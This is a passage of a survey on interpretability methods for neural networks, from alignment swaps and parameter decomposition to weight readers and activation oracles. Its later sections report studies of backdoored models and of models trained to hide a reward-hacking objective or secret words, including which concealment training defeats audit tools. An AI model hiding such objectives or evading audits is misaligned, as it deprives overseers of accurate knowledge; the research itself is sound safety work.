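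Their second case is more worrying because the proposed algorithm agrees with the model's normal answers. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and a plausible algorithm for this has a variable for carrying the one. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, a successful swap should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier searches with rotations had failed to find this variable. The slightly more flexible map succeeded, so anyone who looked only at the accuracy of the swaps would have reported that the model has a carry variable.

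The researchers then removed the two dimensions. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions instead left it at 99.12 per cent on average. Addition therefore depends little, if at all, on the original two dimensions, although other components may have compensated for their loss.

They also moved the activations to points all over the two-dimensional plane and recorded the output at each. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. When they repeated this for singular and plural subject-verb agreement, each sentence already lay in the region that produced its own verb form. Mapping outputs this way is a useful check on any claimed feature because it shows whether the direction that separates the inputs also changes the output. Llama could still represent the carry somewhere else, perhaps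 nonlinearly.

### Choices in the analysis

Searches for circuits don't need an alignment map, but they have other settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale measured how much these settings matter for GPT-2 small on the task with the two names. He varied seven of them, using only options from published code: how to score each connection, what to put in place of a removed activation, which altered sentences supply the replacements, how to compare the circuit with the full model, how strict a threshold to apply, how to word the prompts, and which prompts to sample.

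Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale summarised each circuit by where the behaviour happens and how many components it involves, such as "late layers, few components". Two randomly chosen combinations gave different summaries 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common summary, from 41.1 per cent of the combinations, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common, from 28.5 per cent, placed it in the late layers.

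Much of this variation comes from the size of the circuits. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, the statements still differed 27.1 per cent of the time. The most influential single choice was how to compare the circuit with the full model, but holding it constant reduced the original figure only to 59.4 per cent.

The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections, and two circuits were hardly more likely to be right on the same sentences than their overall accuracies would predict. These results count against the idea that the circuits are different views of one mechanism, although a network may contain several circuits that do the same job. The circuits were not arbitrary, though. At a fixed size, the full statements differed for 27.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 42.3 per cent for random circuits. The study covers one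 small model and one task, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, reporting one circuit from one set of choices gives little evidence about whether another competent researcher would have found it.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Since a network's algorithm is hard to identify, it might be easier to check only whether two networks use the same one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, March 2026) proposes a way to do this. Its method is based on the principle that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

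The method makes variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then tests whether a variant's activations are closer to those of its own parent or to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear function maps one set of activations to the other. If the networks share an algorithm, each should be closer about half the time. The score is 1 when the split is even and 0 when the parent is always closer.

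Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, turned each program into a transformer, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks from the same program scored high. Four of the programs sorted the list first, and pairs from different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average. The other two programs looked for duplicates by counting, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network scored 0.01 on average.

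They then compared language models on the task with the two names. Earlier researchers had found that Pythia models of all sizes use much the same circuit for this task, and that GPT-2 models use a different one. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a large one.

The method shares some of the other methods' problems. One needs a circuit to know which components are safe to alter, and Mahale's results suggest that the circuit will depend on how one looks for it. Linear similarity can also be high for networks that do different things, as the comparison of network A with a counting network showed. Averaging over many variants should help, but Sun and Toneva's clearest evidence comes from programs they wrote themselves.

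### What a successful swap establishes

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem that any algorithm fits any network. They still defend the definition behind it, which says that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network after some permitted translation. They argue that even an elaborate translation gives real control over the network's output, but may not give a good explanation. They think this is why people feel that some networks don't "really" implement an algorithm.

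They illustrate this with two circuits for the four-object task. The first computes whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the two results. The second computes whether w = x and works out the final answer directly from all four objects. No part of the second circuit compares only y and z. But its final answer agrees with its result for w and x exactly when y and z match, so one can define "y = z" in terms of those two values and translate the second circuit into the first. This translation makes interventions more complicated. To set "w = x" to "yes" without disturbing "y = z", one has to fix the variable for "w = x" and also rewire the final answer so that it depends only on y and z.

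Geiger, Harding and Icard see little reason to prefer one description to the other if the goal is only to explain a fixed list of answers. But usually we also want to know what the system will do next. A child who uses the first circuit and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow should immediately be able to compare pairs of arrows, because the comparison is a separate step that works on any objects. They therefore suggest judging an explanation by how well it predicts behaviour on new inputs, and possibly after further learning.

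Sutter and colleagues' own results give this standard some support. The flexible map failed when the people in the test sentences had different names from those in the training sentences, as a lookup table would, since it would have no entries for the new names.

The largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested begins to learn the task with the two names at about training step 3,000. The most flexible map was almost perfect from the start of training, whereas maps of one or two layers became perfect only later. A linear map came close only at the end, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. This suggests that training moved the relevant information into a simple form. Sutter and colleagues find this interpretation tempting but say they cannot justify it formally, and in some cases the linear map scored higher than the model itself.

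Geiger, Harding and Icard list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the representation must be able to be wrong. Probes test only the first condition, but swaps can test the other two because a successful swap makes the network act on a false value, for instance by treating two different objects as the same.

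Suppose a linguist, using only a rotation, finds a few dimensions in a language model that seem to store the subject of a sentence. Swapping their values between sentences changes the verb, even when the sentences contain new words or the subject is in a new position. Suppose also that the same search fails on the model before training, that removing the dimensions disrupts agreement, and that each sentence's activations, before any swap, already lie in the region that produces its verb form. The linguist could then reasonably say that the model uses a representation of the subject in sentences of this kind. A claim that the model represents syntax trees would need similar swaps for phrases inside other phrases, along with a comparison against algorithms that use only word order.

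The linguist would learn much less from a failed search. Llama does arithmetic almost perfectly, but no rotation has revealed a variable for the carry. The model must either encode the carry in a form that rotations miss or add by some other method.

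## Reading the weights directly

Probes, autoencoders and swaps all require running the network on inputs, and a disposition that none of those inputs triggers may leave no trace in the activations. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5) from three inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its output is above zero only when all three are 1. If the test inputs never include that case, its recorded activations are all zero, just like those of a unit that does nothing. But its weights show the condition directly. Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that the weights and architecture together determine what a network does with every possible input.

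The initial weights can also contain an innate bias before the network shows any behaviour worth testing. The hidden weights of Anguita and colleagues' diagonal linear networks are an example. We can interpret those weights only because a formula links them to what gradient descent will do next, and nobody has such a formula for a language model.

Weights are harder to read than activations, partly because there are so many of them. In the four-layer language model described below, the main activation vector for a word has 768 numbers, while a single matrix in a hidden layer has 768 × 3,072, or about 2.4 million. A weight also means little on its own, because its effect depends on the activations it multiplies and on what later layers do with the result. In addition, the symmetries described earlier mean that many different sets of weights can compute the same function. Perhaps the greatest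 difference is that weights provide far fewer examples to compare. To learn what a direction in the activations encodes, a researcher can run thousands of sentences through the network and compare the vectors. But a network has only one set of weights, so the researcher has to split it into parts or collect many networks to make comparisons.

### Splitting a matrix into parts

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into a sum of parts, only a few of which are needed for any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a version called adversarial parameter decomposition to a small language model.

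Each part is a rank-one matrix, which one can write as a column vector u times a row vector vᵀ. Its effect on an activation vector x is

(u vᵀ)x = (v · x)u

so the part reads how far x points along v and writes that amount along u. A weight matrix W is then

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where Δ is whatever the parts leave over. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues train the parts to have four properties:

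- They add up to the original weights. The remainder Δ makes this exact, and a penalty keeps Δ small.
- Each input needs as few parts as possible. A second network looks at the activations and gives every part an importance g_c between 0 and 1 for each word, and training pushes these values down.
- The output stays nearly the same whichever unimportant parts one removes, in any combination.
- Each part is as simple as possible. Besides limiting parts to rank one, the researchers penalise parts that are important very often, which helps to separate unrelated jobs that happen to fit into one matrix.

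A small example shows why the third property has to cover every combination. Let W be a 2 × 2 matrix that copies its input, and let the data consist of two inputs, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). The natural decomposition has one part that copies the first number and one that copies the second. Input a then needs one part, and b needs both. But we could also make up a part for each input, P_a = a aᵀ and P_b = b bᵀ, and let the remainder absorb the difference from W. P_a alone turns a into a, and P_b alone turns b into b, so every input now needs only one part. This decomposition is just a lookup table. It fails if we leave the remainder off and turn P_b back on while a is the input:

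P_a a + P_b a = (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.36, 0.48)

The answer should have been (1, 0). In the natural decomposition, turning on the unneeded part changes nothing, because the second number in a is zero.

During training, the researchers therefore replace the weights with

W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ

where each m_c can be anything from g_c to 1, and m_Δ anything from 0 to 1. A part with importance 1 stays fully on, while a part with importance 0 can take any strength. Nobody could test every combination, so some are random and others come from gradient ascent, which searches for the strengths that damage the output most. (The measure of damage is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ.) Training then adjusts the parts and their importances to reduce the damage.

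### A language model in 10,000 parts

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and it learned from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 internal matrices but not the ones that translate words into vectors and back. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and the model needed 205 of them per word on average. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different parts switched on. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same error.

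| Version | Error | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

Together, the parts reproduce nearly all of the model, but the ones marked as important for each word leave out a good deal. The third property also holds only approximately, because removing supposedly unimportant parts can still severely damage the output. A search for a damaging combination of removals produced a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit faint interference from circuits that hardly matter, but they can't yet say how much robustness is enough.

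They compared their parts with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation vector. When each method used its usual training objective, parameter decomposition raised the error less for a given number of active elements. When the transcoders also trained on the model's final output, the best of them did better, raising the error by about 0.2, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for parameter decomposition. However, transcoders trained on the original activations raised the error by about 3 when given activations that earlier transcoders had altered, while parameter decomposition did about equally well with original and altered activations. The transcoders had learned to predict well under particular conditions rather than learning what each layer computes.

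Their first circuit study concerns the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They found 150 parts that this prediction depends on. The strongest route carries the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer. The second strongest starts from the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

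A search without adversarial ablations returned only six parts, which lie on the same two routes. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But an adversary that could vary the other parts brought it below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the 150-part circuit. The six parts are enough to produce the word but don't suppress the routes that lead to other words. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have the same flaw, because researchers found them without adversarial tests.

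For "The prince lost his crown", another six parts were enough to produce "his". When the researchers ran the princess sentence with those six, the model also predicted "his". They suggest that the model may default to a male pronoun unless something contradicts it. This is the closest they come to finding a disposition, but the evidence comes from the kind of small circuit that failed the adversarial test.

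The researchers also edited the model by hand. They found six parts in one matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and changed the output of one of them so that the model would continue with "o", the mouth of a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects. A LoRA correction trained on ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby words but more on other text, and one trained on 947 examples had fewer on both. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they picked an easy case. The result still supports their interpretation of the part, because they based the edit on that interpretation, without training on examples.

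### Which decomposition?

Two runs of adversarial parameter decomposition on the same model produce related but different parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part with its nearest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the reading directions and 0.48 for the writing directions, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81 in one version. The researchers doubt that a single correct decomposition has to exist, since a network may have a range of equally good ones.

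In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) found stronger agreement between runs by splitting into parts only the mechanisms that a chosen set of target inputs needs. Everything else stays in the remainder Δ. On ordinary text, the remainder stays fully on. On the target inputs, an adversary can weaken or remove it, so the parts have to function without it.

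They applied this to the same four-layer model, targeting CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. This took about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts. A model made of only these parts behaved much like the original on CSS (a KL divergence of about 0.6) and much less like it on every other language tested (2 or more). On English, it mostly predicted "the".

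Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed a 12-layer model on two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". They chose two pairs of parts, each pair containing one part specific to each line, and swapped what the two parts in each pair write. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its output on other text hardly changed. The training objective did not require the parts to survive such a swap, so this is good evidence that they correspond to something in the model. But the associations are short and memorised, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect more general knowledge to be harder to isolate.

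*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) starts by observing that a weight matrix generally has many possible decompositions. The 2 × 2 copying matrix, for example, is the sum of a part that reads and writes along (1, 0) and a part that reads and writes along (0, 1), but it is also the sum of two such parts along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If the activations always lie along (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first decomposition needs one part per input and the second needs two. The reverse is true if they always lie along one of the diagonals. The weights are the same in both cases, so we need the activations to determine which decomposition describes what the network does.

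Cao and colleagues' method learns a sparse code for the activations together with the parts of a weight matrix. Each entry in the code stands for a feature and switches one part on or off, which ties each part to a feature. Training requires the code to reproduce the activations and the active parts to reproduce the matrix's output. Adversarial parameter decomposition instead has to judge parts by their effect on the model's final answer, which becomes difficult in deep models. Cao and colleagues could work with much larger models, but they decomposed only one matrix in each for their main comparison.

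In that comparison, a language model had to pick the odd one out of five texts, four on which one part was active and one on which a different part was active. For a matrix in the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time with the new method and 20 per cent of the time, the same as guessing, with adversarial parameter decomposition. Cao and colleagues also worked with a matrix from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B. They left out the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, because adding it had mixed or negative effects on their results. Without it, their method has less protection against parts that work like entries in a lookup table. Like sparse autoencoders, the method also favours the features that vary most, because its code is trained to reproduce activations.

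All three methods rely on running the network on data to determine which parts matter, so they would not identify the unit that responds only when three inputs are on if that combination never occurred in the data. Its weights would end up in the remainder or in parts that seem unimportant on all of the data. An auditor could look there for anything unusual, but the methods wouldn't explain what they found.

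A preference for one representation over another is harder to find, even with the right data. Suppose a network has learned to form questions from ambiguous examples and, like the one Ahuja and colleagues studied, contains both a linear and a hierarchical subnetwork. The two subnetworks give the same answers on those examples, so either could replace the other. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that their method may lose mechanisms that are redundant in this way. If the data included examples that separate the rules, the parts might show which rule the network follows and how, but not which rule the learner favoured at the start. Finding the initial preference would require decomposing the network at several points in training, or decomposing many networks trained on different data.

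### Readers trained on many networks

With many networks, researchers can treat each set of weights as an example and train a program to predict a property of the network from them. In 2020, Thomas Unterthiner and colleagues predicted the accuracy of small image classifiers from simple statistics of their weights, without running them on any images. The predictions accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Atkinson notes that much of the later work has also tried to infer how well networks perform or the settings used to train them.

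In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions about the weights of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters. A small adapter turned each row of their weights into a vector that the language model could take in alongside a question.

Kabra and colleagues first tested whether the language model could use the weights to calculate a small network's output. After about 2,000 training steps with almost no progress, it suddenly learned to multiply a row of weights by a vector. When it had to chain all the steps of a whole block of the network in one call, its accuracy stuck at 45 per cent, the same as if it had ignored the block's weights. The researchers then divided the task into five calls to the language model, one for each multiplication by a matrix, and used ordinary code for the steps in between.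 With this help, it simulated unfamiliar networks with 99 per cent accuracy.

For the second experiment, the researchers trained a reader on about 4,400 networks with harmless faults, such as units that never respond. They then tested it on networks with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. None of the training networks had a backdoor. The reader answered 13 questions about each test network, and the researchers combined the answers into a suspicion score.

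The detection score was 0.93 on one kind of backdoor and 0.81 across four kinds. This score is the probability that a randomly chosen network with a backdoor looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. One hand-made statistic scored 0.93 on the kind that suited it but 0.45 on another, while the reader scored between 0.74 and 0.89 on each of the four.

The reader wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean networks at the setting where it detected 94 per cent of the backdoors. Suppose one network in a hundred has a backdoor. Out of 10,000 networks, the reader would flag 94 of the 100 with backdoors and 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones, so fewer than 5 per cent of its alarms would be right. The method is also hard to scale, because a large model has far too many weights to fit into a language model's input.

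Knowing how to simulate networks did not help the reader find backdoors. When Kabra and colleagues started the reader's training from the simulator, its score across all four kinds fell from 0.81 to 0.73. They explain that the diagnostic questions are about statistics of the weights, which the reader can work out without following the computation. The reader therefore detects signs that often accompany a backdoor rather than the backdoor's mechanism.

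Such a reader could also be trained with preferences as its labels. One could measure by behaviour which of two rules each of many networks favours, then train the reader to predict this from their weights, perhaps even from their initial weights. Neither Unterthiner and colleagues nor Kabra and colleagues tried this. A reader could also succeed for the wrong reason. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, favoured opposite rules in the two-layer and three-layer bracket networks, so a reader trained on two-layer networks might learn to predict nesting from small weights, and then get three-layer networks wrong.

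### General-purpose models as readers

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra could read weights without special training. Given the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network as text, and no tools, Astra recognised the game as Breakout and put its confidence at 99 per cent. The paper also reported that Astra improved a language model's mathematics by editing 0.016 per cent of that model's weights. But the next day, Honnibal (2026) pointed out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra made the edits by writing Python programs, so the editing result is little evidence that it can read raw numbers.

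Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the reading test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12, but fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, which shows that the models were using the weights. They relied mostly on the input layer, where the weights for each square of the board form a rough map of where things appear. A person can see the same map in a simple heatmap. On three games the researchers had invented, Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed how the game worked.

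Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could distinguish a small language model with a planted malicious behaviour from a clean one. It succeeded in all ten attempts when the behaviour was planted during the model's original training, and in seven out of ten when it was added by later training. Like Kabra and colleagues' reader, Astra could detect an anomaly but not identify it. It never identified the trigger or described the behaviour.

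*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) investigates how much of such a reading comes from the weights and how much from the reader. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, but no tools or class names. Some of its local calculations were impressive. It correctly worked out that one network had received about three training updates, and it identified from the output layer which classes the network treated as similar.

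The model was much less reliable at identifying what the classes meant. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures of animals and vehicles, and the model correctly named both the collection and its ten classes. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which leaves the network otherwise unchanged. The model still found the four outputs that belonged together, but it named them by CIFAR-10's usual order, so it described cars and trucks as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

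With less famous data, the model relied on prior knowledge. It mistook networks trained on photographs of fast food for CIFAR-10 networks. It also misidentified a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy as one that recognised animals, and labelled its output for trees "frog". Most of these were single runs with one model, and following so many weights without a calculator may be beyond any reader. Still, the renumbering test shows that the grouping came from the weights and the names from the model's prior knowledge, a distinction that a correct answer would have hidden.

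This is a serious problem for questions about representation. If a model trained on the research on syntax in neural networks reports that a set of weights favours trees, it may only be repeating what that research led it to expect of a recurrent network or a transformer. The one result about a disposition is also discouraging. Ahmed mentions that in Takehi and colleagues' own tests, Astra couldn't identify from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to agree with its users), although it could after inspecting their attention patterns.

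### Describing a change in the weights

A change in weights can be easier to interpret than the weights themselves, because subtracting the old weights from the new ones removes most of what the network already knew. In 2025, Avichal Goel and colleagues introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains a language model to describe how fine-tuning has changed it. They first make many fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known change and a description of it. They then train a single LoRA adapter to make any of these versions correctly describe its own change when asked. Finally, they add the adapter to a version whose change was not in the adapter's training data.

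Goel and colleagues tested this on hidden behaviours and on newly learned facts, and the models could describe both accurately. The changed weights help produce the answer, and the adapter is trained to describe their effect in words, so nobody has to decode the list of numbers. Kabra and colleagues point out that this method requires the original model for comparison, whereas their own reader needs only one network's weights.

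An adapter of this kind might be able to report a new preference that a model acquired in fine-tuning, if the adapter's training included such changes. It could not report a preference that was innate with respect to that fine-tuning run, meaning one the original model already had, because that preference is not part of the change that fine-tuning made.

### Networks built to be readable

Researchers can also avoid the problem by building networks whose weights are easy to read. Goworek and colleagues studied an extreme case, a network for playing Breakout that Astra had written number by number, without training. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Two language models that could analyse the weights but not run the network each translated it into a short program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network tracks where the ball will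 land and ignores the bricks.

This works because the network started as a program. No simple program exists for recognising handwritten digits, and when Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network for that task, the results averaged 50 per cent accuracy, while a trained network with the same architecture reached 97 per cent. Networks written this way are still useful for testing interpretation methods because their mechanism is known. The same could apply to preferences if someone wrote a chosen representation into the initial weights and then trained the network further.

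In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code in the normal way, except that they forced nearly all the weights to stay at zero, so each unit had only a few connections. They then removed every part of the model that wasn't needed for a simple task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar prediction error, and small enough to follow connection by connection.

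One of their tasks, closing brackets in nested lists, is close to the linguists' question. The model must close one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the current item is nested. A programmer would probably track this with a stack. The sparse model instead uses one attention head to average a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a later head to check whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that extra text would dilute the average and cause the model to make mistakes. In this case, the weights showed clearly that the model represents nesting as an estimate of depth, not as a tree or a stack.

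Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparser networks were easier to read but worse at predicting text, though making the networks larger improved this trade-off.

Sparse training also complicates the study of innate preferences, because the rule that keeps most weights at zero is itself an inductive bias. It may favour solutions that need few connections, such as a running average. An ordinary transformer trained on the same code might represent nesting in another way. Gao and colleagues have begun to train sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with added layers that translate between the two models' activations, but they describe these results as preliminary.

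## Audits of models with a deliberately hidden preference

The most direct way to test whether a method can find a hidden preference is to train one into a model and try to find it with that method. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on documents describing an unwanted objective, a form of reward hacking (getting a high score from the training process in ways the developers didn't intend). They then trained the model to conceal the objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it.

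Marks and colleagues also introduced a way around such concealment. A chat model normally writes the assistant's replies, but an auditor can make it write the user's next message instead. The training to conceal applied to the assistant's replies, so what the model writes as the user may still reveal what it learned.

Four teams are too few to compare methods, and nobody can play the game again once they know the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues avoided these problems by replacing the human teams with language models that investigated the same target.

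### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to 56 target models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of hiding it. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents in which evaluators observe the behaviour. To hide the behaviour, they collected conversations in which a model's replies contained admissions of it, rewrote the replies to remove the admissions, and trained on the result. For the stronger form of concealment, they also used the original admissions as examples of replies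 to avoid.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could chat with the target and usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of target and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
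| Writing the user's message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Dictating the start of a reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the target's activations, but without the helper model, which writes many varied prompts at once, they did no better than ordinary chat. This was partly because the investigator used them poorly. It never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The honesty direction made the audits worse because it led targets to report faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

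Five tools, including sparse autoencoders and the activation oracles described below, used activations. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on document-trained models with weaker concealment, but made almost no difference on demonstration-trained models with the same concealment. When concealment was stronger, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for demonstration-trained models. The average success rate was lowest, at 22.2 per cent, on demonstration-trained models with stronger concealment, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on these models.

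These averages combine very different results for different behaviours. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. For the document-trained version with weaker concealment, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two text-based tools. For the models that flattered Anthropic researchers, none of the activation tools helped. Making the model write the user's message worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when concealment was weaker, because the model often wrote messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic.

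The investigator did not always make use of the evidence its tools found. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features about the input and output format of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to narrow this gap between finding evidence and using it, so the low scores may partly reflect the limits of Haiku 4.5.

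The success of text continuation also depends on how the researchers instilled the behaviour. On document-trained models with weaker concealment, its success rate reached 86.6 per cent. The model may reproduce something like its training documents when asked to continue raw text, which would explain this result. An auditor who finds those documents can identify the preference, but a preference that came from the architecture or the random initial weights would have no such documents to find.

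### Asking one model about another's activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. It differs from the weight reader of Kabra and colleagues mainly in its input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built oracles for Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle started as a copy of the model it was to read.

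The question to the oracle contains placeholder symbols, one for each activation vector. In the three open models, when the oracle has processed its second layer, the researchers add the vector v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The formula gives v the same length as h, so vectors from different layers have comparable strength. The oracle then runs as usual and writes its answer.

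For these models, the training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the instructions a model received | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |
| Classifying a text | 336,000 | Is this statement true? |
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | Which words came just before this? |

The third task needs no labels, since any text supplies its own answers. All the training activations came from the original models. The audits tested whether the oracle could also read fine-tuned models and report things that appeared nowhere in the text those models were processing.

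In one audit, 20 versions of Gemma had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the network's internals. In another, a version of Llama followed coded instructions that it would not reveal. The oracle recovered the instructions 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier internal method. In a third, the task was to identify which gender a model had learned to assume for its user, and the oracle again beat the earlier internal methods.

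The fourth audit examined models fine-tuned to give bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle described the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations, and an investigator received this description. The investigator scored 2 out of 5 on average, the same as with an earlier method. A score of 2 means that it identified the topic but did not detect that the advice was bad. Higher scores may have been impossible because most of these models behaved normally on other topics.

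In all four audits, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier internal method, and in three they matched or beat the best method of any kind.

The oracle still missed much of what the models had learned. Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle the activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. It correctly answered questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" about 14 per cent of the time for the open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The fine-tuned open models answered over 80 per cent of such questions correctly when asked directly, but some of this knowledge may not have been in the activations for the name alone. The researchers also warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly and was not trained to express uncertainty.

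### A word the oracle reads but does not report

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on activations from the model under investigation can make it worse. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to play the secret-word game with one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained one oracle on activations from the original model and others on activations from the fine-tuned versions, using the same questions each time. The table shows how often the oracles identified the secret word of models that had trained only on the game and gave helpful hints.

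| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| Models with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Models with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The blind spot was specific to the word. When a model had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

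Bersia and Gaintseva distinguish whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle reports it. They trained a linear probe on the oracle's own late activations, and it identified the secret word far more often than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The word was therefore still present after most of the oracle's layers, but the oracle rarely gave it in its answer. They also removed the changes that training had made to the oracle, a few layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the right word the most. This is stronger evidence than the probe result, since the oracle could not have recovered the word this way if its activations had lost it.

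A plausible reason is that the secret word left a trace in the oracle's training activations whatever the right answer was, so the oracle would have made fewer errors by ignoring that trace. The study doesn't establish this, and it covers only one model and five words. The effect was also smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the word.

If the effect is general, it would make innate preferences particularly hard to detect with an oracle. Karvonen and colleagues could train their oracle on the original model because the secret was added later, through fine-tuning. A model with a preference present from the start has no earlier trained version without it. Any oracle trained on that model would be exposed to the preference throughout training, which is the condition that produced the blind spots.

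### Descriptions that need no questions

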